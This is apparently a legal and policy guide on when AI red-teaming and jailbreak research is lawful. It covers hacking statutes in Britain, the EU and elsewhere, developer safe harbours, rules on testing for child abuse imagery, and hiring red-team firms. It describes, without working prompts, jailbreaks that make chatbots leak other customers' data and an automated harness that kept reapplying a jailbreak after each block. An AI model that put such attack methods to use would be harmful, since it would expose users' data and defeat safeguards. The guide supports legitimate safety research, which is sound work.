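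Section 17 makes access unauthorised if the person has no right to control access "of the kind in question" and no consent from anyone who does. In *Allison* (1999) the House of Lords applied this to an American Express employee who looked at customer accounts beyond those assigned to her, and held that her permission to see some accounts did not extend to the rest. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user's consent to see his own records does not cover a stranger's.

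It is less clear whether a jailbreak exceeds the consent given to the user. The Act counts running a program as access to it, so the answer depends on what the developer has agreed to. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who had sent about five million emails to a former employer argued that anyone with a mail server consents to receiving mail. The High Court held that this consent does not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A developer could similarly argue that it consents to prompts, but not to prompts written to defeat its safeguards. The comparison is weak, though, because Lennon was trying to overwhelm the server, which a jailbreak does not do.

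Two other sections matter to AI testers. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that are intended to impair a computer or recklessly risk doing so, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. A researcher who plants an instruction in her own test mailbox runs little risk under it. If she puts the same text on a public web page, strangers' AI assistants may read it and delete something, and a prosecutor could call that reckless. Section 3A punishes supplying an "article", which includes electronic data, while believing that someone is likely to use it for a hacking offence. It could cover a published prompt that extracts other people's data.

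Prosecutions of well-meaning testers are rare, but they happen. Raywood cites the conviction of Daniel Cuthbert, a security practitioner who had tested a tsunami appeal's website because he suspected it was fake. In 2012 a court sentenced Glenn Mangham, a student, to eight months in prison for getting into Facebook's systems. He said he had meant to report what he found, as he had done for Yahoo. The Court of Appeal halved the sentence.

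The law also affects people who are never prosecuted. NCC Group, a security firm, told Raywood that its lawyers thought prosecution unlikely but that a listed company cannot plan to break the law. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police visited Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack.

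Parliament has already written a defence for testers into another statute, the Data Protection Act 2018. The Act makes it an offence to re-identify people in anonymised data, but section 172 protects someone who did so to test the anonymisation, meant no harm and reasonably believed the test to be in the public interest. The tester must also tell the data's controller or the Information Commissioner without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible. This defence might help a researcher who gets a model to identify people in anonymised training data, but it does not apply to a charge under the Computer Misuse Act.

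### Where the British reform stands

Campaigners have spent years asking for a similar defence to hacking charges. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* lists a series of amendments that members of Parliament proposed and then withdrew. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for such a defence, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill* reports that this clause was also withdrawn, after the minister Kanishka Narayan assured the committee that the government only had to decide how to reform the Act.

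Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), published on 13 May, promises a National Security Bill that will update the Act, give the police new powers and "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". It does not mention a statutory defence or conditions for one. On 3 December, Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced that the same bill would ban ransom payments by public bodies, but did not mention researchers. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, described the bill that day as forthcoming, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that the government had given no timetable for the ransomware measures. The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which ministers introduced in June, is a separate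 bill about bodies that work for foreign powers, as Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) explains. In December 2026, the old law therefore still applied to researchers in Britain, and the government had not published the text of a new one.

The only detailed account of the conditions comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, from May 2026, the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. The researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability, carry out the test in person, be a British national and hold an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. Officials told the sources that about 300 people have this accreditation, or roughly 0.4% of the profession. The Home Office replied that it was still refining its proposal.

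If the government keeps to these conditions, the defence will be almost useless for testing AI. Scanning means checking many machines for known weaknesses, which is unlike a conversation with a chatbot. A model's answers vary, so a tester who has to stop after the first leak can't tell the developer how often the model leaks data, or even whether it made the data up. AI testers also use scripts or other models to send most of their prompts, and The Record found that the plan did not address whether work by an AI system would count as testing in person.

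Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that tying the defence to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". CyberUp would rather have a court look at what the researcher did. Under its proposal, which Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) outlines, the court would consider whether the benefits outweighed the harm, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to limit the risk, what she intended, and whether she was competent. This defence could protect a hobbyist with a chatbot account, but she wouldn't know whether it covered her until her trial.

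The Record reports that the government worries a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The industry answers that other countries with better protections have had no trouble convicting hackers. This is weak evidence, because several of those protections are new and few defendants can have tried to abuse them.

Prosecutors can already drop a case that does not serve the public interest. When a researcher told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation, the officer gave this as a reason not to worry. Researchers reasonably objected that nobody can get insurance or instruct staff based on such a remark. In England a company can also bring a private prosecution, although the Crown Prosecution Service can take the case over and stop it.

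### What the EU requires

Directive 2013/40/EU sets minimum rules on hacking for every EU country except Denmark. Article 3 requires these countries to punish intentional access to an information system "without right" if the person breached a security measure to get in, at least in cases that are not minor. Other articles cover interference with systems or data, interception, and tools for committing these offences. The maximum sentence must be at least two years.

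These are minimum rules, so a country may also punish people who bypass no security measure. A country may also exempt some access from punishment, because the directive defines access "without right" as access that the owner or another right-holder has not authorised, or that national law does not permit, and it leaves each country to decide which cases are minor. Under the preamble, member states should try to provide legal ways to find and report security gaps, but no article requires them to.

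The preamble is more useful to someone who has jailbroken a model. Recital 17 states that breaching a user policy or terms of service should not bring criminal liability if the breach is the only basis for the case. Recitals guide courts without binding them, but this one gives European researchers protection similar to what the Justice Department's policy gives Americans. A developer would have to argue that the model's safeguards are a "security measure" and that the user infringed them. As with the gates in *Van Buren*, that argument is easier to make about a filter that separates customers' records than about a model's refusal to write a phishing email.

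### Four national answers

Belgium was the first to change its law, and since February 2023 it has exempted people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission. The rules are now in its cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024. Researchers must act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm and do no more than is necessary to verify the flaw. They must send a first notice to the system's owner and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full one within 72 hours. They may publish only with the Centre's agreement. For some sensitive public bodies, such as the intelligence services, they need written permission beforehand.

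Portugal followed in December 2025 with Decreto-Lei 125/2025, which added an exemption to its cybercrime law. To qualify, a researcher must intend only to find vulnerabilities she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She must report them at once to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and seek no economic advantage beyond her ordinary pay. The law forbids some techniques, including denial-of-service attacks, malware, phishing and social engineering. Computer Weekly also reports that she must delete any data within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

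Dutch researchers have no statutory exemption. Instead, under a policy letter of December 2020, prosecutors consider whether the person acted in an important public interest, went further than necessary, or could have used a less intrusive method. Courts consider similar questions. In 2013 a court fined Henk Krol, a politician who had logged into a medical laboratory's system with a password a patient had given him. The court accepted that exposing the weakness served the public, but he had opened and printed more files than he needed to prove it existed.

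Germany drafted an exemption for people who look for security flaws, but it never became law. Section 202a of the criminal code allows up to three years in prison for gaining unauthorised access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under this law. While investigating a fault for a client, he had found a plain-text password in a company's software that gave access to a database of about 700,000 customers. In November that year the justice ministry published a draft that would have made access lawful if it was necessary to find a flaw and the person intended to report it. The governing coalition collapsed two days later, and the draft lapsed.

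The next coalition also promised legal certainty for security research, but the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, was still asking for the change in August 2026 (*Zeit zu handeln*). CyberUp nevertheless includes Germany in its list of countries that protect researchers, according to Computer Weekly. A German researcher would be unwise to rely on that list. Changing the criminal code would not settle everything either, because trade secret and copyright law also affect this work, according to Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*.

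| Condition | Belgium (law) | Portugal (law) | Netherlands (prosecution policy) | Germany (2024 draft, lapsed) | Britain (plan as reported in May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find and report a flaw, without fraudulent or harmful intent | Only to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them | An important public interest | To find a flaw and report it to the owner, the manufacturer or the federal security office | Scanning of internet-facing systems |
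| Proportionality | Only what is necessary to verify and report the flaw | Only what is necessary; some techniques banned | No further than necessary, and by the least intrusive method | Only what is necessary to find the flaw | Stop as soon as a flaw appears |
| No gain | No express ban on a reward | Nothing beyond ordinary pay | No fixed rule; motive counts | No condition | None reported |
| Time to report | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full one | Immediately | As soon as reasonably possible | No deadline | None reported |
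| Data deletion | No fixed period | Within 10 days of the fix | No fixed period; taking too much counts against the researcher | No condition | None reported |

Portugal's condition on gain could exclude bounty hunters from the exemption. An employee of a security firm can draw her salary, but someone who tests a chatbot in the hope of a reward is seeking an economic advantage. A bounty hunter would be safer if the programme's rules already permitted the test, because she would then have the owner's consent and wouldn't need the exemption.

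### Japan and Malaysia

Japan has no exemption for research, but its law is unusually clear about jailbreaks. The Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access punishes people who enter someone else's password or other identification code, or who get around an access control, which it defines as a function that checks such a code before letting the user in. A model's refusal doesn't involve checking an identification code, so a jailbreak from the researcher's own account appears to fall outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a prompt that brings up another customer's records, since a login normally protects them.

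Malaysia has just replaced its computer crimes law with a stricter one. Sallehuddin and Rahim reported in July that the new act is meant to bring the country into line with two international conventions on cybercrime (*Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better*, 2026). Intentional access "without authorisation or lawful excuse" carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 100,000 ringgit, according to Malay Mail's *Govt tables Cybercrime Bill in Parliament to replace outdated computer crimes law* (2026). The deputy prime minister presented the bill as an answer to the misuse of AI, among other threats, but he was referring to criminals who use AI, not people who test it. A researcher could argue that good-faith testing is a lawful excuse, but the offence does not mention research.

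### How far these laws fit AI models

None of these offences or exemptions was written with the testing of AI models in mind. The British and EU laws are older than today's chatbots. Portugal's is not, but like Belgium's, it covers vulnerabilities in information systems. Both countries adopted their current rules along with the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a technology product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. A chatbot that leaks data has such a weakness, but harmful or biased answers may fall outside this definition, as they do in the CVE catalogue.

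A researcher who has committed no offence doesn't need the exemption, so its scope often won't matter. But if a prosecutor persuades a court that a jailbreak was unauthorised access, and that the exemption doesn't apply because harmful text is not a vulnerability, the researcher would be worse off than someone who had broken into a database and reported it.

The conditions also fit AI poorly in other ways. Portugal bans social engineering, which normally means deceiving people, but many jailbreaks work by telling a model a false story. A court would probably not extend the ban to lies told to software, though nothing in the exemption rules it out. The ten-day deadline for deleting data starts when the flaw is fixed, and some flaws in models may never be fixed. Belgium's 24-hour deadline for the first notice leaves little time to find out whether a model has leaked a real person's address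 or invented one, so a researcher there should send the notice even if she is still unsure.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but it does not protect outsiders who do the same work uninvited.

### One test in three countries

Suppose a researcher in Lisbon tests a shop's chatbot that runs on servers in Frankfurt and belongs to a company in California. She asks in several ways for another customer's order, and on the fifth attempt the chatbot shows her one. She stops and reports the flaw the same day.

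She is probably safe in Portugal if she also tells the national cybersecurity centre and later deletes the order. But the exemption covers only Portuguese offences. The EU directive requires Germany to claim jurisdiction over attacks on systems in its territory, wherever the attacker is, and German law has no exemption for her. She could argue that a chatbot that complies on the fifth request was not "specially protected", but the programmer in Jülich lost even though anyone could read the password he used. Whether she is prosecuted would depend largely on the company, because German prosecutors normally pursue this offence only if the victim complains.

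If the company did complain, Germany could in theory issue a European arrest warrant. For computer crime, the country receiving the warrant does not check whether the act is also a crime under its own law, as long as the maximum sentence is at least three years. The maximum under section 202a is exactly three years. Portugal could still refuse because the researcher acted on Portuguese soil. A warrant over one leaked order is very unlikely, but her exemption under Portuguese law would not rule it out. American law may also apply, because the CFAA covers computers abroad that affect American commerce.

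Her position changes if she works somewhere else:

- **London.** The Computer Misuse Act applies because she is in Britain, even though the server and the company are not. She meant to see someone else's order, so she may have committed the offence with the first prompt, which the chatbot refused. If only the company were in Britain, the Act would not normally reach her.
- **Brussels.** She has 24 hours to notify the company and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. Her exemption has no more force in Germany than the Portuguese one.
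- **Amsterdam.** Prosecutors would ask whether five attempts were more than she needed. They have been lenient in a case that crossed borders. In December 2020 they decided not to charge Victor Gevers, a Dutch researcher who had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account, because he had acted as an ethical hacker.
- **Berlin.** German law applies twice over, to her and to the server, and she has no exemption anywhere.
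- **Tokyo.** She used nobody else's password, but a prosecutor could argue that her prompt got around the login that protects the other customer's order.
- **Kuala Lumpur.** She would have to persuade a court that research is a lawful excuse.

An ethical hacker may not know which of these laws apply, because cloud companies move work between data centres and a chatbot's user cannot see where an answer comes from. She can reduce the risk by following the strictest conditions from each country, which means stopping at the first leak, reporting it within a day, asking for no money and deleting the data. Doing so would still not give her a defence in Germany or Britain. The owner's consent would help her in all of these countries, because each defines the offence as access without permission.

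## Permission from the developer, and what it cannot cover

Outside researchers usually rely on a safe harbour, a passage in the developer's disclosure policy or bounty rules that gives permission in advance to anyone who follows those rules. Developers seldom send them a letter permitting a particular test.

### What a safe harbour promises

The most valuable part of a safe harbour is the authorisation, since most hacking laws depend on whether access was authorised. A company cannot give orders to a prosecutor, but once it has permitted a test of its own system, the prosecutor will struggle to prove that the access was unauthorised. The company also promises not to sue the researcher or report her to the police. In Germany, where prosecutors normally wait for the victim to complain, that promise may protect her better than anything in the criminal code.

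A company also has to waive any of its terms of service that would prohibit the test it has permitted. Many safe harbours add that if somebody else takes the researcher to court, the company will state that she acted in good faith. The company is offering only evidence, so she still has to pay her own lawyer.

In return, the researcher normally has to test only the systems on the company's list, leave other people's data alone, report what she finds and not demand money for her silence. The consequences of a small mistake depend on the policy's wording. GitHub promises not to take action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy, so a researcher who misreads a rule keeps her protection. IBM's stricter policy lists test methods it does not authorise and requires the tester to stop as soon as she has established that a vulnerability exists or has come across sensitive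 data. If a model fails only some of the time, she should first ask IBM how many attempts it will accept.

### The 2024 proposal

Companies wrote the older safe harbours to cover research on security flaws. In their March 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to extend them to research on any behaviour that a usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons. They had compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but these covered little beyond conventional security research, and Anthropic and Meta kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that power can withdraw its promise if the findings embarrass it. Cohere permitted adversarial attacks on its model, provided testers reported any forbidden output immediately.

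The team also knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had shown with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and opening another account is difficult when the company has also blocked her credit card and email address. The team found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney).

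The comparison of policies is the stronger part of this evidence, because anyone could check it at the time. The paper's account of researchers' experiences comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved, and they acknowledge that they did not hear from people who had been too worried to start research. The suspensions show that developers sometimes punish good-faith research, but not how often.

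Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed two commitments. Under a *legal* safe harbour, the company would treat the research as authorised, bring no claim under hacking or copyright laws, and waive its terms for it. The company would not be the sole judge of whether the research was done in good faith. Under a *technical* safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would not restrict research because the results might hurt the company. It would also have research proposals reviewed independently and promptly, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts it closed by mistake.

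The researcher's duties come mostly from conventional security testing. She is expected to stay within scope, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she is expected to stop, report it at once and delete her copies.

In January 2024, OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by adding "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, although the proposal's authors still found the scope ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the same authors, repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the original review of seven companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor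 and Longpre, 2024), a memo to policymakers, described the threat of a ban as implicit. A developer can discourage research by banning only a few people, because others see what happened to them.

A developer may also call unwelcome prompting hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. An independent researcher could face the same accusation with far less money than the newspaper to answer it.

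### HackerOne's two statements

The bounty platform HackerOne has turned the legal half of the proposal into standard wording. It launched its Gold Standard Safe Harbor for ordinary software in November 2022 (HackerOne, 2022) and announced a separate statement for AI research on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, said the new statement was needed because the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

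The table compares HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* with HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

| Clause | Ordinary software (2022) | AI systems (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability | Accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct a potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome |
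| Manner | Designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public | The same |
| Use of the findings | Mainly to make that class of device, machine or service, or its users, safer | Mainly to make the AI system or its users safer |
| Authorization | The company treats the research as authorised | The same |
| Legal action | The company will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections | The same |
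| Terms of service | The company waives restrictions that conflict with good-faith research | The company exempts the research from restrictions that might interfere with it, "on a limited basis" |
| Complaint by someone else | The company will take steps to make the researcher's good faith known | The same, if she asks and the company has the information |
| Conditions | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines, while the programme is active | The company owns or controls the system, and the researcher reports to it while the programme is active |
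| Examples of bad faith | None in the statement | Withholding findings until paid; needless damage or taking sensitive data; copying the system to build a competitor |
| Other companies' systems | Not covered | Not covered |

The words "unintended outcome" are the most important addition. The 2022 statement gives little protection to a researcher who finds age bias in a hiring model, while the AI statement covers her if the employer has adopted it. HackerOne also dropped the word "solely" from the definition, which helps people who test partly for a bounty or an academic paper.

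Other changes are less helpful. The AI statement applies to research "reported to us", and someone who tests for a month without finding a flaw may have nothing to report. Suing her would embarrass the company, but read literally, the statement does not rule it out. The purpose clause is also narrower, because it refers to the AI system itself, whereas the 2022 wording protects work that makes a whole class of products safer. An academic who compares six chatbots to publish a ranking might have to explain how her work makes each one safer.

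Neither statement mentions account bans, so both leave out the technical half of the 2024 proposal. A company that exempts research from its terms arguably cannot close a researcher's account for violating them, but HackerOne's wording does not require adopters to keep an account open, hear an appeal or restore access.

In its guide to both statements, HackerOne tells customers that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not remove protection retroactively after a disagreement. These principles answer the complaint about "sole discretion", but a researcher may find them harder to enforce because they are in the guide and not in the statements. HackerOne also explains that adopting a statement does not change which systems are in scope, so a company can display the badge for AI research and still exclude its main chatbot.

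HackerOne's launch announcement names no AI developer that has adopted the AI statement. It mentions Anthropic only as a customer of the platform. New programmes get the 2022 statement by default, but a programme's owner has to switch on the AI statement, which adds a badge to the programme's page. A researcher should look for that badge and save a dated copy of the page before she starts.

The best available figure for the older statement is rough. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) by pwnkit, which makes an automated hacking tool, counted 171 programmes with the Gold Standard out of 590 visible to its account, or 29%. It did not count the AI statement. pwnkit keeps the underlying data private. Its post is dated 6 May but describes a rule change of 11 May as already made, so the text or the date must have changed.

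The same audit found that 131 programmes banned automated tools, 259 had no rule about them and only two expressly allowed them. pwnkit sorted the policies by keyword search, so it will have misclassified some. Even so, the lack of permission is a problem for AI testers, who often need a script to send the same prompt hundreds of times. The Gold Standard protects people who try to follow the programme's guidelines, and a researcher who runs a script that they forbid will have difficulty claiming that she tried.

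### What the largest developers promise

OpenAI's protection is spread over several documents. As of July 2024, its bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd extended its safe harbour to research on model issues. Researchers had to use only their own accounts, report findings without setting conditions, and keep details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI denied the safe harbour to anyone who used threats or extortion. As of June 2026, its general disclosure policy had no safe-harbour wording and referred readers to the bounty page for the rules.

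In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty for safety and abuse problems. Among other things, it covers ways to get around account suspensions and controls on automation. A tester can hardly verify these without doing something that normally gets an account closed, and OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how it will treat testers' accounts. The programme excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. A researcher with an ordinary account who jailbreaks ChatGPT therefore cannot assume that the safety bounty protects her.

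Anthropic's disclosure policy, which CyberScoop quotes, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Researchers should do no more than they need to prove that the vulnerability may exist. Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing. The word "sole" could cause trouble for academics, who usually want a publication as well as a fix. A more basic problem is that a harmful answer may not count as a reportable vulnerability. The separate jailbreak bounties have their own rules, and participants should rely on those instead.

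Google had a bounty programme but no safe harbour when Longpre and colleagues reviewed it in 2024. Unlike most of the other companies reviewed, it gave users some explanation when it blocked a request. The review left out Microsoft, which publishes a legal safe harbour for its bounty programmes, as does its subsidiary GitHub. GitHub's version protects security research and coordinated disclosure, and promises to give a researcher's name or contact details to a third party only with her written permission. None of these policies clearly helps someone who studies biased or dangerous answers.

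Of these four companies, only Anthropic could adopt HackerOne's AI statement by changing a setting. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, and Google and Microsoft run their own programmes, but any of them could copy the wording.

### Evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

All four companies have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, combines both halves of the 2024 proposal. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to its model after release, and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find.

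The evaluators must meet five conditions. They may not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission, or deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. They may not use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety, or use their findings to threaten the company or others. They must follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which may not let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

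This promise is stronger than anything in HackerOne's statements, because a ban in response to a test would count as technical retaliation. But it protects only evaluators to whom the company has given access, not someone who jailbreaks the same model from a personal account. The company publishes the criteria and chooses among the applicants. It may also skip this process for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. Evaluators are not parties to the Code, so if a signatory broke its promise, they would probably have to complain to the European Commission's AI Office instead of suing.

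### Rights that belong to someone else

A developer can give permission only for what it controls. Longpre and colleagues describe their proposed safe harbour as protection from civil liability, not criminal liability. Permission has no effect on a charge that does not depend on it, such as using a forged identity document. A company's promise to keep a researcher's name confidential also does not override a court order to disclose it.

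A developer's permission does not waive its customers' rights. If a chatbot shows a researcher someone's medical history, the developer can forgive the intrusion into its system, but that person may still have a claim under privacy law. This is why nearly every policy tells testers to stop when they see other people's data. HackerOne tells the companies it works with that a clear statement of authorization may also help them distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach that they would have to report to regulators. Privacy laws differ on this, and a company that relies too heavily on the argument may miss a legal deadline for reporting.

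Suppliers are the easiest to overlook. The bug in ChatGPT's custom versions that exposed part of a cloud system began in OpenAI's software, but a tester who followed it further would have been exploring Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI's consent would not have covered. The same problem arises when AI assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts some findings about these connections but requires testers to obey the terms of every third party involved. If an assistant can reach a calendar, a payment service and a document store, the tester may need to read the terms of all three services as well as the developer's before testing.

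A deployer's permission has a similar limit. Suppose a bank builds its customer chatbot on another company's model and adopts HackerOne's AI statement. The bank can authorise tests of its own software and promise not to enforce its own terms. It cannot promise that the model's developer will do the same, and the developer may notice a stream of forbidden requests and cut off the bank. The bank should settle this with the developer before it invites anyone to test the chatbot, and tell researchers what the two have agreed.

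### Testing for child sexual abuse material

No safe harbour can make it legal to create or keep an image that the criminal law forbids. An image generator that produces sexual images of children has one of the worst flaws an AI system can have, so developers and outsiders have good reason to look for it. But testing for it directly, by asking for such an image, may be a serious crime even if the developer has requested the test in writing.

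US federal law prohibits knowingly producing, distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material. This includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and altered pictures of an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children who do not exist, including drawings, and neither law has an exception for testing AI.

A narrow defence covers people who possess fewer than three illegal images, promptly destroy them or report them to the police, and show them to nobody else. It applies to possession, not production, so it suits a researcher who asked for a beach scene and got an illegal image much better than one who asked for the illegal image. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed, on free-speech grounds, a charge against a man accused of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home. It would be unwise for testers to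 rely on that ruling, because the government appealed and the man still faced charges of producing and distributing the images.

Reporting the flaw is also dangerous, because attaching the image to the report distributes it and leaves a copy with the bounty platform. American online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A developer that has promised in its safe harbour not to report good-faith researchers may therefore be legally required to report this researcher. She should describe what happened in words, send no image, and ask a lawyer about what is on her computer.

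Some research avoids the images altogether. In 2023 David Thiel at Stanford searched for abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. He compared digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images and had a Canadian child-protection centre verify matches. He could therefore identify illegal material in the training data without looking at it. But this method could not show what a finished model would generate on request, which is what a safety tester most wants to know.

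Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for testing models that may generate illegal content. Britain has gone furthest towards doing this. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, it is an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child or a realistic imitation of one. People charged with possessing or sharing such an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but that defence does not cover making one, which includes generating one while testing an AI model.

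In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce images of child sexual abuse. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said experts would help design safeguards to keep illegal material from leaking and to look after the testers, who may have to see it.

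The power depends on regulations, so the legislation alone does not authorise anyone. A tester in Britain needs regulations that are in force and an authorisation that covers her or her employer, and a letter from the developer cannot replace either. The government designed the scheme for organisations, so it also offers little to independent researchers. That restriction is easier to defend here than in the planned reform of the Computer Misuse Act. A hobbyist can test a chatbot for data leaks without harming anyone, but every successful test for abuse images creates another one, which someone has to store securely or destroy.

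### Would criminals claim to be researchers?

Developers can object to wider safe harbours because someone who wants help with a cyberattack will claim to be a researcher, and the company cannot know that person's intentions. Most of the published answers come from people who want safe harbours, including Longpre and colleagues, who concede that the counterarguments deserve more attention and that nobody has measured the effects.

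Their main answer is that protection should depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. An impostor who used a model's answer to attack a hospital would violate the condition to avoid harm, and one who kept a dangerous jailbreak to himself would violate the condition to report it. This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour, because the developer gives up its right to sue people who behaved well but can still sue or report everyone else.

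Judging people by their conduct after the fact works less well for account bans. If a model gives someone a working recipe for a nerve agent, the damage may be done long before anyone reviews what that person did. A developer has to decide within minutes whether to block an account, and at that point a researcher and a criminal may have typed the same words.

Longpre and colleagues suggest pre-registration as a way around this. Before starting, a researcher would give the company her name, institution and account ID, along with the forbidden topics she plans to test and a timetable. If the company's filters flagged her account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If she had registered, they would check whether her institution was recognised, whether her prompts matched the plan, and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. If they were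 still worried, they could suspend her account and contact the institution.

A criminal could lie on the form, but he would also need a university or research organisation to vouch for him. The proposal would let such organisations approve their own researchers and hold them responsible for any misuse. One precedent comes from social media research, where the University of Michigan has acted as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data. But many people who find jailbreaks have no institution, so a system designed to prevent favouritism would shut them out. OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers has a different weakness. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects the members, commissions the work and decides who gets it, so it may never give an assignment to a critic it dislikes.

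Independent review of bans seems the most promising of these ideas because it does not require the company to trust anyone in advance. The company can suspend a suspicious account immediately, and an impostor gains nothing while waiting for the decision. A real researcher might lose access for up to 30 days, the time limit that Longpre and colleagues suggest, and then get her account back. They would offer this appeal to people who had registered their plans, but a developer could open it to everyone. A hobbyist without a university affiliation could then show the reviewer her prompts, her notes and the reports she had sent.

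## Hiring a red-teaming firm: scope, access, independence and records

A red-teaming firm negotiates its permission with the client, so it does not have to rely on a published safe harbour. It can ask for access that outsiders don't get, such as a copy of the model without its safeguards, and the client can ask for confidentiality in return. The bank in the earlier example, which built its customer chatbot on another company's model, might now want to pay a firm to attack it. Most of the published detail on such arrangements comes from developers who commission tests of their own models, but the bank has to settle much the same points.

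### What the test should find out

A red-teaming firm needs a specific question, because "Is the chatbot secure?" is too vague to answer. A bank could ask whether a customer with an ordinary account and a week to try can make its chatbot reveal another customer's data. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests of whether its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A comparison requires the same tools and budget for every model, whereas a test of safeguards should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could carry out.

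The question should include the budget because results depend on it. OpenAI cites a test of simulated network attacks in which AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Results also depend on the attacker's tools. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built software that kept reapplying the jailbreak after each block. A tester who typed every prompt by hand might have reported a much weaker attack.

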